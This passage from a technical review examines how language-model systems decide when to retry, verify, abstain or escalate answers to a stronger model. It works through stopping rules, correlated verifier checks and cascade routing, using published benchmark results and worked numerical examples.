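Uscidda and colleagues compared the fallbacks on 500 competition problems with a strict threshold of 0.99. Backing up was more accurate than restarting and used fewer tokens. Stopping and keeping the best candidate both used even fewer tokens but were less accurate.

A likely reason is that restarting throws away good steps, while keeping the best candidate builds the rest of the solution on a step that is probably wrong. But the comparison counts "I don't know" as an error, so stopping might still be better for a system that mainly needs to avoid wrong answers. The token counts also exclude the verifier, which ran about 20 times per problem at this threshold.

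### Uncertainty and tests as triggers for rewriting code

When the answers are programs, a system can run them, which allows a direct comparison between an imperfect trigger and an almost exact one. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on three small code models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters.

The imperfect trigger was a classifier that used the generator's hidden states at the end of the program to estimate semantic entropy, here a measure of how much several sampled programs vary in behaviour. The generator sampled new programs until the estimate fell below a threshold, up to a limit of five attempts. If no estimate fell below the threshold, the system returned the program with the lowest one. The other trigger ran the program's tests, and the generator sampled again until a program passed, with the same limit.

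The table gives the number of problems solved, calculated from the published accuracies. HumanEval contains short programming exercises, and BigCodeBench contains harder tasks that use real software libraries.

| Benchmark | Generator | Problems | First program | Retry on uncertainty | Retry until tests pass |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEval | Llama-3.2-3B | 31 | 12 | 9 | 14 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 31 | 25 | 24 | 27 |
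| | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 31 | 19 | 18 | 27 |
| BigCodeBench | Llama-3.2-3B | 155 | 42 | 37 | 57 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 155 | 46 | 40 | 58 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 155 | 28 | 37 | 59 |
| Total | | 558 | 172 | 165 | 242 |

Retrying on uncertainty lowered accuracy in five of the six cases, but in two of those the loss was only one problem each. The total number of problems solved fell by only seven, so the evidence that these retries do harm is weak. It is clearer that they brought no overall benefit, and they took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long as writing one program.

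The trigger was poor at finding errors. On HumanEval, its correlation with correctness was between −0.20 and −0.48, where −1 would be perfect. The classifier predicted semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.88, but semantic entropy misses errors that the generator makes consistently. Each retry also replaced a program generated without randomness with a sampled one, which could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

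Retrying based on test results shows how much a better trigger could have gained. This is close to a best case, because the tests that triggered retries appear to be the same ones that graded the final programs. The first programs failed on 386 problems, and retrying until the tests passed solved 70 of these, or 18%. The uncertainty trigger therefore missed problems that retrying could have solved. On the other 316 problems, the generator did not find a working program in five attempts, even though every failure was detected.

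### Using logs to find what failed

A retry system may perform worse than hoped because its gate sends mostly right answers to the second attempt, or because the generator does no better when it retries the wrong ones. Overall accuracy looks much the same in both cases, so developers need to log the first answer, its score, the gate's decision, and every later answer with its score. They then grade the first and final answers for a random sample of questions, including those where the gate accepted the first answer.

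Sun's published counts allow this kind of analysis.

| First answer | Accepted | Retried, final answer right | Retried, final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 4,175 | 3,024 | 107 | 7,306 |
| Wrong | 510 | 2,912 | 1,304 | 4,726 |

The gate rejected 4,216 of the 4,726 wrong answers, or 89%. It also rejected 43% of the right ones, causing many unnecessary retries. The second attempt corrected 69% of the wrong answers it received and made only 3.4% of the right ones wrong. This low rate explains why asking every question again did no harm in Sun's experiment. A developer with these logs would keep the second attempt and could look for a gate that rejects fewer right answers.

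If many wrong answers pass the gate, the system needs a better predictor or a stricter threshold. If the gate catches them but retrying corrects few, the second attempt needs new information or a different method. If the second attempt often replaces right answers with wrong ones, the system can keep the first answer unless the new one scores clearly higher. If the log contains right answers from later attempts that the gate also rejected, more attempts won't help much.

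On labelled test questions, developers can also replace the gate with a perfect one that rejects every wrong answer and no correct ones. Ye and colleagues used this test to find that detection was their main limit. If accuracy barely improves with a perfect gate, a better predictor isn't worth building until the second attempt improves. A random gate that rejects the same number of answers shows how much of the gain comes from retrying alone. In the CodeLlama experiment by Botta and colleagues, retrying alone contributed almost nothing.

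### A second attempt for each kind of answer

For short factual answers, the system should retrieve documents and ask again with them in the prompt. A wrong name or date often comes from something the generator learned incorrectly, so new samples are likely to repeat the error. If there is no source to search, revision makes most sense when there are only a few possible answers, as in multiple choice. Otherwise, abstaining is usually safer than asking for another guess.

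For mathematical answers, a good starting point is to take a majority vote over several new attempts when the first answer scores low. This needs only a predictor for whole answers and a way to match final results. If the developer has a reliable verifier for individual steps, backing up to the last correct step can save the correct part of a long solution. For arithmetic errors, a calculator is better than either method.

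For **code**, the system should run tests and try again when they fail. The error message can go into the next prompt as a critique, although Rakasi and colleagues only sampled new programs. If there are no tests, writing some is likely to be more useful than retrying when uncertainty is high. Model-written tests need checking too, since about three in ten of the tests CodeLlama wrote for even a very simple function were wrong or duplicates.

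**Long-form answers** are hard to vote on because no two are the same, and rewriting a whole report to fix one sentence could introduce errors into the correct ones. The system can instead split the answer into claims, score each one, look up sources for the low-scoring ones and revise only the sentences that contain them. This is the least certain of these recommendations, because the experiments described here used multiple-choice questions, mathematics, brackets and code, where right and wrong are much easier to define.

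## Deciding how many attempts to allow

A system that retries rejected answers needs a limit on the number of attempts. Without one, it would keep retrying questions that the generator can't answer until the gate accepted a wrong answer. The best limit depends on the generator, the gate, how much the questions vary in difficulty, and how bad a wrong answer would be.

### When all questions are equally hard

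Start with a generator that has the same probability p of being right on every question and every attempt. With a true-accept rate β and a false-accept rate α, the gate accepts an answer in each round with probability:

q = pβ + (1 − p)α

A question remains unanswered after T rounds only if the gate rejects all T answers, which happens with probability (1 − q)^T. This gives the coverage and the accuracy of the accepted answers:

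coverage after T rounds = 1 − (1 − q)^T

accuracy of accepted answers = pβ / q

The second formula does not contain T, so answers accepted in round five are exactly as accurate as those accepted in round one. Allowing more rounds increases the number of questions that receive an accepted answer.

Suppose p is 0.66, β is 0.9 and α is 0.2, so q is 0.662. Coverage is 66.2% after one round, 88.6% after two, 96.1% after three and 98.7% after four. Accuracy is 89.7% throughout.

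Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the same accuracy from odds, meaning the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after acceptance = odds before × β/α

In the example, the odds before the check are 0.66/0.34, or 1.94 to 1. The gate multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, giving 8.7 to 1, or a probability of 89.7%. If β equals α, the odds stay the same however many times the system retries.

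The odds rule also shows that the first priority is to reduce α, the rate at which the gate accepts wrong answers. Halving α from 0.2 to 0.1 raises accuracy from 89.7% to 94.6%, while raising β, the rate at which it accepts right answers, to 1 would increase accuracy only to 90.7%. The system never reconsiders a wrong answer it has returned, but another attempt can replace a right answer that the gate rejected. A stricter threshold is therefore more practical when the system allows more attempts.

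*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems that an agent writes patches for. A language model scored each patch, and a problem with no accepted patch counted as a failure. With one attempt, applying an acceptance threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches and there were no further attempts to replace them. The paper's planning method, SPLIT, used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

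### When some questions are harder

Later rounds are less accurate because real questions differ in difficulty. For example, 1,000 questions might include 700 easy ones (p = 0.9) and 300 hard ones (p = 0.1). The generator's average accuracy is still 66%, and the gate still has β = 0.9 and α = 0.2.

In round one, the gate accepts 83% of answers to easy questions and 27% of answers to hard ones. That leaves 119 easy and 219 hard questions for round two, so the share of hard questions rises from 30% to 65%. It reaches 89% before round three and 97% before round four.

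| Round | Questions tried | Generator right | New right answers | New wrong answers | Accuracy of new answers | Total coverage | Total accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 66.0% | 594 | 68 | 89.7% | 66.2% | 89.7% |
| 2 | 338 | 38.2% | 116 | 42 | 73.5% | 82.0% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 180 | 19.0% | 31 | 29 | 51.3% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| 4 | 120 | 12.3% | 13 | 21 | 38.7% | 91.4% | 82.5% |

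The gate multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4.5 in every round, but the starting odds keep falling. The accuracy of new answers eventually approaches 33.3%, the accuracy on hard questions alone. If the system retried until it had answered every question, 78.3% of its answers would be right.

A developer who used the average p of 0.66 for every question would expect 98.7% coverage and 89.7% accuracy after four rounds. The actual figures in this example are 91.4% and 82.5%, so the calculation overstates both.

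Measured success rates show a similar spread. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that Llama-3-8B had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 competition mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The measured rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

The example simplifies by giving every new wrong answer an independent 20% chance of acceptance. If most new attempts repeat a rejected error and get the same low score, later rounds add fewer wrong answers than the table shows, but also fewer right ones. Developers should therefore measure each round's accuracy instead of calculating it from average rates.

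### A rule for when to stop

Let a right answer earn 1, let a wrong answer cost c, and let an abstention count as zero. If a share a of the newly accepted answers is right, a round improves the total when a is greater than c(1 − a). Rearranged, the condition is:

a > c / (1 + c)

The accuracy of each round's new answers is the relevant measure for deciding how many attempts to allow. Total accuracy also includes the good answers from earlier rounds, so it falls more slowly and can look acceptable long after new rounds have started to do harm.

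| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Accuracy needed | Rounds to allow in the example |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50.0% | 3 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 2 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 1 |
| 9 | 90.0% | 0 |

If each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, the third round is just worth running, with 51.3% of its answers right, and the fourth is not. At a penalty of 4, only the first round is worth running. A second round would add 116 right answers and 42 wrong ones, and the wrong ones would carry a total penalty of 167. At a penalty of 9, even the first round loses value, so the system would need a stricter gate before it could answer anything.

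These limits assume that computation is free. At a cost of 1, round three takes 180 attempts for a net gain of only 1.6. If an attempt and its check together cost more than about 0.9% of what a right answer earns, the system should stop after two rounds.

Developers can estimate the accuracy of each round by generating several answers to each labelled test question, grading and scoring them all, and replaying the retry loop with the answers in different random orders. Later rounds need many test questions. Round three in the example has only 60 newly accepted answers, so the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about 13 percentage points, and 1,000 test questions would be too few to tell whether 51.3% is really above 50%. Replaying the loop makes better use of the answers but does not add hard questions.

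### Resampling programs until they pass their tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, measured the effect of repeated attempts on programming exercises. They accepted a program if it passed the unit tests supplied with its benchmark, either HumanEval or MBPP. These tests miss some bugs. For example, one exercise asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a model's program also converted each number to a whole number. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. To decide which programs were correct, the researchers therefore used the larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

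They left out exercises where a correct program could fail the original tests, so β was effectively 1 and all of the gate's mistakes were false accepts.

With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the returned programs approaches a ceiling set by the share of passing programs that are correct. For many of the weaker models, this ceiling was below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time, so no number of retries could bring them level with it.

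Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best limit on attempts when wrong programs carry a penalty. They generated 200 programs for each HumanEval exercise and replayed the retry loop 1,000 times with the programs in random order. A right program added 1 to the score, and a wrong one subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though the calculation ignored the cost of computation. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

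The limit on attempts varied between models when wrong programs did little harm. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose sharply with further attempts. It rose much more slowly for the Code Llama models, so they could use many more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

They explain the general decline with a theoretical model that, like the example above, divides exercises into easy and hard. For Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of exercises were easy, with a success rate of 0.87, and the rest were hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The tests accepted a quarter of wrong programs. Under these assumptions, 84% of newly accepted programs are right in round one, 58% in round two and 42% in round three. The stopping rule then allows two attempts if accepting a wrong program has a cost of 1, and one attempt if the cost is 4.

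All of these experiments used tests written by people. Stroebl and colleagues did not evaluate learned predictors, and they point out that model-written tests would also reject some correct programs.

### Do learned predictors show the same limits?

Later studies repeated parts of this work with language models as the gate. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, prompted models to judge one another's answers without training them on correctness labels. In one experiment, they paired each of 12 models as generator with each of the same 12 as judge. The generator tried a question up to ten times, and the system returned the last answer if the judge rejected all ten.

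They predicted the benefit of each pairing from one round of checking, by subtracting the generator's ordinary accuracy from the accuracy of the accepted answers. Across the 144 pairings, this prediction correlated considerably more strongly with the measured benefit at ten attempts than at three. As with unit tests, then, how accurately the predictor accepts answers limits how much retries can help.

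The prediction is better for comparing judges than for forecasting how much retrying will help. When questions differ in difficulty, a prediction pooled over all of them overestimates the gain. In the example with 1,000 questions, the pooled prediction would be a gain of 23.7 percentage points (89.7% minus 66%), but retrying until the gate had accepted an answer to every question would gain only 12.3 points.

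*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* extends the comparison to eight prompted judges and 19 reward models (models trained to score answers). It also confirms Zhou and colleagues' finding that a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to catch. On HumanEval+, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the ceiling for weak models because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, so they can still make up a smaller share of its accepted programs than of Vicuna-7B's.

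At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 reward models showed the same pattern, passing wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The difference disappeared when each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its right answers passed. A correctness predictor also has a threshold to adjust, unlike a pass-or-fail test.

A good gate may still bring little benefit if the retry is poor. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several ways of using a second answer after a detector had flagged the first. Replacing every flagged answer raised the number of correct answers by eight. Using further evidence to choose between the two answers raised it by 15, increasing accuracy from 27.82% to 28.96%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The retry prompt included a diagnosis of the error, which was essentially always right in training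 but right only 59% of the time on the test questions.

A system can also generate a fixed number of answers and return the one with the highest score, instead of stopping at the first acceptance. The result then depends on how accurate the predictor's highest scores are. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested this with a score that combines several weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy was between 86% and 93% with 4 to 64 answers per problem, compared with about 81% when prompted judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA's science questions, accuracy was about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

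A fixed number of attempts is therefore unlikely to suit every system. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used a small labelled pilot, typically with 32 answers per question, to choose the number of attempts and checks, then tested that choice on other questions. The choice came within 0.8 percentage points of the best one in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model or the most checks, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

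These studies count right answers and add no penalty for wrong ones. They support the accuracy ceiling for learned gates, but they do not replicate the result of five attempts or fewer with a wrong-answer penalty of 4.

### Checking one answer more than once

Extra computation can also go into checking. Another attempt gives an unanswered question a further chance, while another check makes the gate stricter for every answer. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the exact effect of requiring t checks to accept the same answer. In the notation used here:

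odds after t checks = odds before × (β/α)^t

average attempts until acceptance = 1 / (pβ^t + (1 − p)α^t)

Their theorem assumes that the checks make independent mistakes. This means that a wrong answer that passes one check is no more likely than other wrong answers to pass another, and the same holds for right answers.

With p at 0.66, β at 0.9 and α at 0.2, one check gives 89.7% accuracy and takes 1.5 attempts on average. Two checks give 97.5% and take 1.8 attempts, and three give 99.4% and take 2.1. Attempts rise because each additional check also rejects some right answers.

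Independent checks would also allow more rounds when questions vary in difficulty. With two checks per answer in the 1,000-question example, 97.5% of newly accepted answers are right in round one, 93.9% in round two, 86.5% in round three and 77.9% in round four. With a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, the system can use three rounds instead of one.

| Checks per answer | Rounds | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Attempts |
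|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 594 | 68 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 748 | 33 | 1,736 |

The second design returns more right answers and half as many wrong ones. It needs up to 3,471 checks instead of 1,000, but fewer if it skips the second check whenever the first rejects an answer. The extra checks are worthwhile only if the predictors take little compute and their mistakes are independent.

### When checks miss the same errors

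Checks usually miss some of the same wrong answers, because a convincing wrong answer tends to pass more than one predictor. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, July 2026) presents a theory of this overlap in which each wrong answer has its own probability of passing a check. Some wrong answers are obvious and almost never pass, while others almost always do.

The first check removes mostly obvious errors, so the wrong answers that reach the second check are more convincing on average, and those that reach the third are more convincing still. Similarly, the questions that remain after several rounds are harder on average because the easy ones leave first.

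In one calculated example, half of the answers are right before checking, and the checks never reject a right answer. Each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. The next table shows the accuracy of answers that pass every check, and what it would be if the checks were independent.

| Checks | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy with correlation of 0.3 |
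|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, the actual error rate is about 20 times what a developer would calculate by assuming independence. The two columns match in the first row, so testing a single check does not reveal the problem.

Suppose the same correlation applies to both right and wrong answers in the 1,000-question example. With two checks, the answers newly accepted in the first, second and third rounds are then 94.9%, 87.3% and 73.6% right. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 4, the system should stop after two rounds, instead of the three that independent checks would allow.

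Some wrong answers may pass every check of a given kind. These shared blind spots put a ceiling on accuracy. If the share of wrong answers that no check catches is u, the ceiling is:

highest possible accuracy = p / (p + (1 − p)u)

When half of the answers are right and 10% of the wrong ones always pass, accuracy cannot exceed 91%, however many checks the system runs.

Extra checks can reduce accuracy if they also reject right answers. In another calculated example from Han, a check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. Right answers that almost always pass are rarer than wrong answers that almost always pass, so a long series of checks eventually removes right answers faster than wrong ones. Accuracy peaks at 78.7% with five checks and falls to 62.3% with 20. A formula that assumes the checks are independent would give nearly 100% with 20.

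These figures are theoretical, but real judges' verdicts show a similar difference between useful and redundant checks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used eight language models as judges and picked one at random for each call. On MATH-500, one call accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. The ratio of the two rates, β/α, fell from 1.84 to 1.79, so the gate became slightly worse, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

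On GPQA, the majority vote accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones than a single call. The share of questions solved rose by 1.2 percentage points with four attempts per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. These experiments used a majority vote, while the theory requires every check to accept. Under either rule, further checks help only if they catch errors that the earlier ones missed.

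### Measuring the overlap

Developers can measure how much checks overlap by collecting two verdicts on each of a set of wrong answers. The answers should be the generator's own mistakes, because errors from another source may be easier to recognise and make the checks look more independent than they are. Han cites a study in which 14 open models missed, on average, 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

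Let m₁ be the share of wrong answers that one check accepts, and m₂ the share that both accept. If both checks have the same acceptance rate, the correlation is:

correlation = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

Suppose each of two checks accepts 300 of 1,000 wrong answers. If the checks were independent, both would accept about 90 of the same wrong answers. If both accept 153, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.3. If both accept the same 300, the correlation is 1 and the second check catches no additional wrong answers.

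A fine-tuned classifier or hidden-state predictor normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so the scores from two runs have a correlation of 1. Repeating the check is informative only when the checker is partly random, such as a prompted judge that writes out its reasoning at a temperature above zero.

When developers use two different predictors, they can measure the combined gate directly instead of estimating the correlation. Its α is the share of wrong answers that both predictors accept, and its β is the share of right answers that both accept. They can then use α and β in the odds rule.

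Estimating the ceiling takes many more verdicts per answer than estimating the correlation. Han simulated two sets of 4,000 wrong answers. In one, 10% of the answers passed every check. In the other, the same share had a 97% chance of passing each check, so enough checks would catch them. The ceilings were 91% and 100%, but the two sets looked almost identical with five verdicts per answer and became distinguishable with 50. For the correlation, two verdicts per answer gave an estimate of 0.274 when the true value was 0.30. This method has so far been tried only on simulated data.

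### Adding a different kind of check

If the overlap is high, a different predictor helps more than another run of the same one. Aksu proves that no number of checks based on the same evidence can outperform the best possible decision from that evidence. If two predictors have both wrongly learned that Upton Sinclair won the prize, both will accept that answer, but a check that looks up the laureates can reject it.

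A simpler change is to use a predictor from another model family, which may miss different errors because it was trained differently. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models on nine sets of questions. Gains were largest when models judged answers from another family and smallest when they judged their own. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's. Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall.

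*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulates using four verifiers with independent blind spots, any of which could reject an answer. This lowered the remaining error rate from 25% to 14% but required four checks per question. Sending a random 40% of answers to a perfect checker lowered the rate only to 22%, because most of those checks went to answers that the ordinary verifier could already judge. The simulation did not test sending the perfect checker the answers the verifier was least certain about.

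## Sending rejected answers to a stronger model or a person

More attempts and checks cannot help much when the generator almost never answers a question correctly. The system can instead send the question to a stronger model. A two-model cascade works as follows.

1. The cheap model answers the question.
2. The correctness predictor scores the answer.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the system returns the answer.
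4. Otherwise, the strong model answers the same question, and the system returns that answer without another check.

The average cost per question is c₁ + d × c₂, where c₁ is the cost of the cheap model's answer plus the check, c₂ is the cost of the strong model's answer, and d is the share of questions sent to the strong model. If c₁ is 1, c₂ is 20 and the system sends 30% of questions to the strong model, the average cost is 7, compared with 20 if the strong model answered every question.

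The strong model can also act as the predictor, because reading an answer takes less computation than writing one. Fanconi and van der Schaar estimate cost as a model's size multiplied by the number of tokens, with a higher weight on output tokens. Suppose a question has 100 tokens, an answer has 300, and an output token has four times the weight of an input token. A one-word verdict from the strong model then costs about a third as much as a new answer.

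### Choosing the model before or after an answer

A system can also choose the model before either one has answered, using a predictor that sees only the question. Papers usually call this predictor a router. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) compares the costs of routers and cascades. The cost of a cascade includes every model it calls, and the user waits for all of them. The cost of a router is one answer plus the router's own overhead, which is typically negligible.

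In the example above, a router that sent the same 30% of questions to the strong model would cost 6.7 per question instead of 7. The saving is small because the cheap model's wasted attempts cost little. If c₁ were 10, the router would cost 13 instead of 16, and choosing in advance would be more attractive.

A cascade's predictor, unlike a router's, can use the model's answer. Xiao and colleagues found that this can improve the ranking considerably. A cascade is therefore the better starting point when the first model is much less expensive than the strong one and the user can wait. The two designs also combine well, with the router sending clearly hard questions straight to the strong model and the rest through the cascade.

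### When a stronger model is worth its price

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for a two-model cascade. The system should escalate when:

P(strong model right) − P(cheap model right) > price of the extra call

The price of a call to the stronger model has to be in the same units as correctness. If a right answer is worth $1 and the call costs 10 cents, the price is 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

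Low confidence in the cheap model's answer doesn't show how much more likely the strong model is to be correct. Suppose the cheap model has a 40% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, while the strong model has a 90% chance on one and a 45% chance on the other.

| | Cheap model right | Strong model right | Expected gain | Escalate at a price of 10 points? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
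| Question A | 40% | 90% | 50 points | Yes |
| Question B | 40% | 45% | 5 points | No |

A perfectly calibrated correctness predictor gives both answers a score of 0.4, so no threshold on that score can send A to the strong model and keep B.

The first model's confidence is enough to decide which questions to send to a stronger second model if the second model is equally likely to be right on every question. More generally, it is enough if the expected gain from sending a question falls as the first model's chance of being right rises. Jitkrittum and colleagues find that confidence may not be enough when the second model is a specialist, when some labels are random, or when the questions in use differ from the training questions.

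The rule doesn't require the second model to be better overall. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a cascade that starts with its most accurate judge and passes that judge's lowest-confidence items to the next judge. For three types of hallucination, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was highest when the first judge passed on 20% to 30% of the items. For another type, passing items on made the results worse at every rate tested.

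### Two targets for training the score

A developer can train the predictor to estimate either whether the current answer is correct or how much the stronger model would improve on it. The labels for the second target are the stronger model's correctness minus the cheap model's.

| Cheap model | Strong model | Correctness label | Benefit label |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
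| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

For question A, the average benefit label over many similar questions would be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is the gain used in the rule. This approach requires more labelling, because both models have to answer every training question and the labels become outdated when either model changes. Useful examples are also scarce. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions, escalation would change the result on only 200 of 1,000 training questions.

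Correctness was the earlier of the two prediction targets used in language model cascades. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer was correct. In one experiment, the task was to tell from a news headline which way the price of gold was moving. The system returned the answer from GPT-J, a cheap model, if DistilBERT scored it above 0.96. Otherwise, the system asked J1-L, another cheap model, and returned that answer if it scored above 0.37. GPT-4 answered the remaining questions.

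This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because a cheaper model was right on about 6% of the headlines where GPT-4 was wrong. With a smaller budget, a cascade matched GPT-4's accuracy and cost 98% less. The savings were 73% on a legal task and 59% on a reading task. The prices date from March 2023, when GPT-4 charged 150 times as much per input token as GPT-J.

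Chen and colleagues chose the two thresholds together, under a limit on total cost. Separate thresholds reflect the next model's average accuracy and cost, but not how its chance of answering correctly varies from question to question.

Jitkrittum and colleagues introduced the benefit target for cascades a few months later, under the name Diff-01, and tested it on image classifiers. In one experiment, the first model recognised many kinds of objects and the second specialised in dogs. Escalating whenever the first model's confidence was low sent the specialist many pictures of other things, on which it did worse than the first model. A small neural network trained on the benefit labels learned to send mainly pictures of dogs. Its only input was the first model's output probabilities, so the system could decide whether to escalate without running the second model.

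In another experiment, they gave random labels to the training images in some classes, so both models could only guess on those classes. Routing by low confidence sent these images to the larger model even though it couldn't help, while a benefit-trained score could learn not to send them. But when the second model's strengths were harder to predict, the benefit-trained network fitted its training data well and failed on new images, even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

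### What a second model adds

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) reports the most thorough test of both targets on language models. It covers eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), TriviaQA, MATH (competition mathematics), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

Bouchard compared nine scores. Five came from token probabilities without training. Two were trained on correctness and two on benefit, using either the five token-probability scores or an embedding of the prompt and response. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard tried all available sequences of models and thresholds on half the questions, kept the most accurate one within the budget, and measured its accuracy on the other half. Bouchard repeated this procedure with 50 random splits.

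Averaged over budgets, cascades of at most two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. The next table gives the gains for five of the nine scores. Mean negentropy is an untrained score that measures how concentrated the generator's probability is on a few tokens at each position.

| Benchmark | Mean negentropy | Token probabilities, correctness | Token probabilities, benefit | Embedding, correctness | Embedding, benefit |
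|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 5.72 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.44 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 7.45 | 7.79 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.01 | 5.98 | 6.48 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

The two embedding columns give the fairest comparison of the targets, because both predictors had the same inputs. Training on benefit added 1.3 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks and made no real difference on MMLU. With token probabilities, changing the target added at most 0.6 points. This is probably because an embedding describes the subject of a question, so a predictor can learn which subjects the strong model is good at, while token probabilities mainly show how uncertain the cheap model is.

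The benefit-trained embedding score was the best of the nine scores on TriviaQA, MATH and LiveCodeBench, but untrained mean negentropy did best on MMLU and SimpleQA. Developers should therefore include an untrained score in the comparison before they pay for labels from two models.

Some of the gain in the table comes from cascades using more of the budget, rather than from choosing the right questions to escalate. A single model often leaves part of the budget unspent. If the cheap model costs 1, the strong model costs 20 and the budget is 10, only the cheap model can be used alone, while a cascade can spend the remaining 9 on answers from the strong model. With mean negentropy, the cascades outspent the single models by an average of 35% to 60% of the budget.

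Bouchard also compared the cascades with random escalation at the same rate. With mean negentropy, the cascades did better by 2.6 points on TriviaQA, 1.2 on SimpleQA and 0.3 on MATH. These figures are averaged over escalation rates, while those in the table are averaged over budgets, so they can't be directly subtracted. But on SimpleQA, 1.2 points is so far below the 8.2-point gain in the table that much of that gain probably came from being able to use the strong model at all on a limited budget.

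### Questions that both models find hard

Bouchard derived an identity that explains when a score does better than random escalation. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of the cheap and strong models. A₁ is the AUROC of the score for the cheap model's correctness, and A₂ is the AUROC of the same score for the strong model's correctness. Averaged over all escalation rates from 0 to 100%, the advantage of a two-model cascade is:

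gain over random escalation = p₁(1 − p₁)(A₁ − 0.5) − p₂(1 − p₂)(A₂ − 0.5)

Each term is the covariance between a question's rank by score and one model's correctness. The first is large when the cheap model's wrong answers, which are the ones worth replacing, tend to get low scores. The second is large when questions that the strong model gets wrong also tend to get low scores, which reduces the benefit of the cascade.

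If the cheap model is right 60% of the time, the strong model is right 80% of the time, and A₁ is 0.8, the gain depends heavily on A₂.

| AUROC for the strong model's correctness (A₂) | Gain over random escalation |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 7.2 points |
| 0.7 | 4.0 points |
| 0.9 | 0.8 points |

A predictor that mostly detects hard questions has high A₁ and A₂. It can score very well on an ordinary test of correctness prediction and still be nearly useless for escalation.

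In Bouchard's results on MATH, the correctness-trained embedding score had an average AUROC of 0.748 for the first model's correctness and 0.726 for the final model's, and it beat random escalation by only 0.3 points. On TriviaQA, both AUROCs were lower, at 0.710 and 0.613, but the gain was 2.4 points because the gap between them was larger.

Shared difficulty also helps explain why longer cascades add so little. Bouchard compared cascades of up to three, four or five models with the best cascade of at most two, using each of the nine scores on each of the five benchmarks. In 118 of these 135 comparisons, the longer limit did not improve average test accuracy. The largest gain was 0.43 points.

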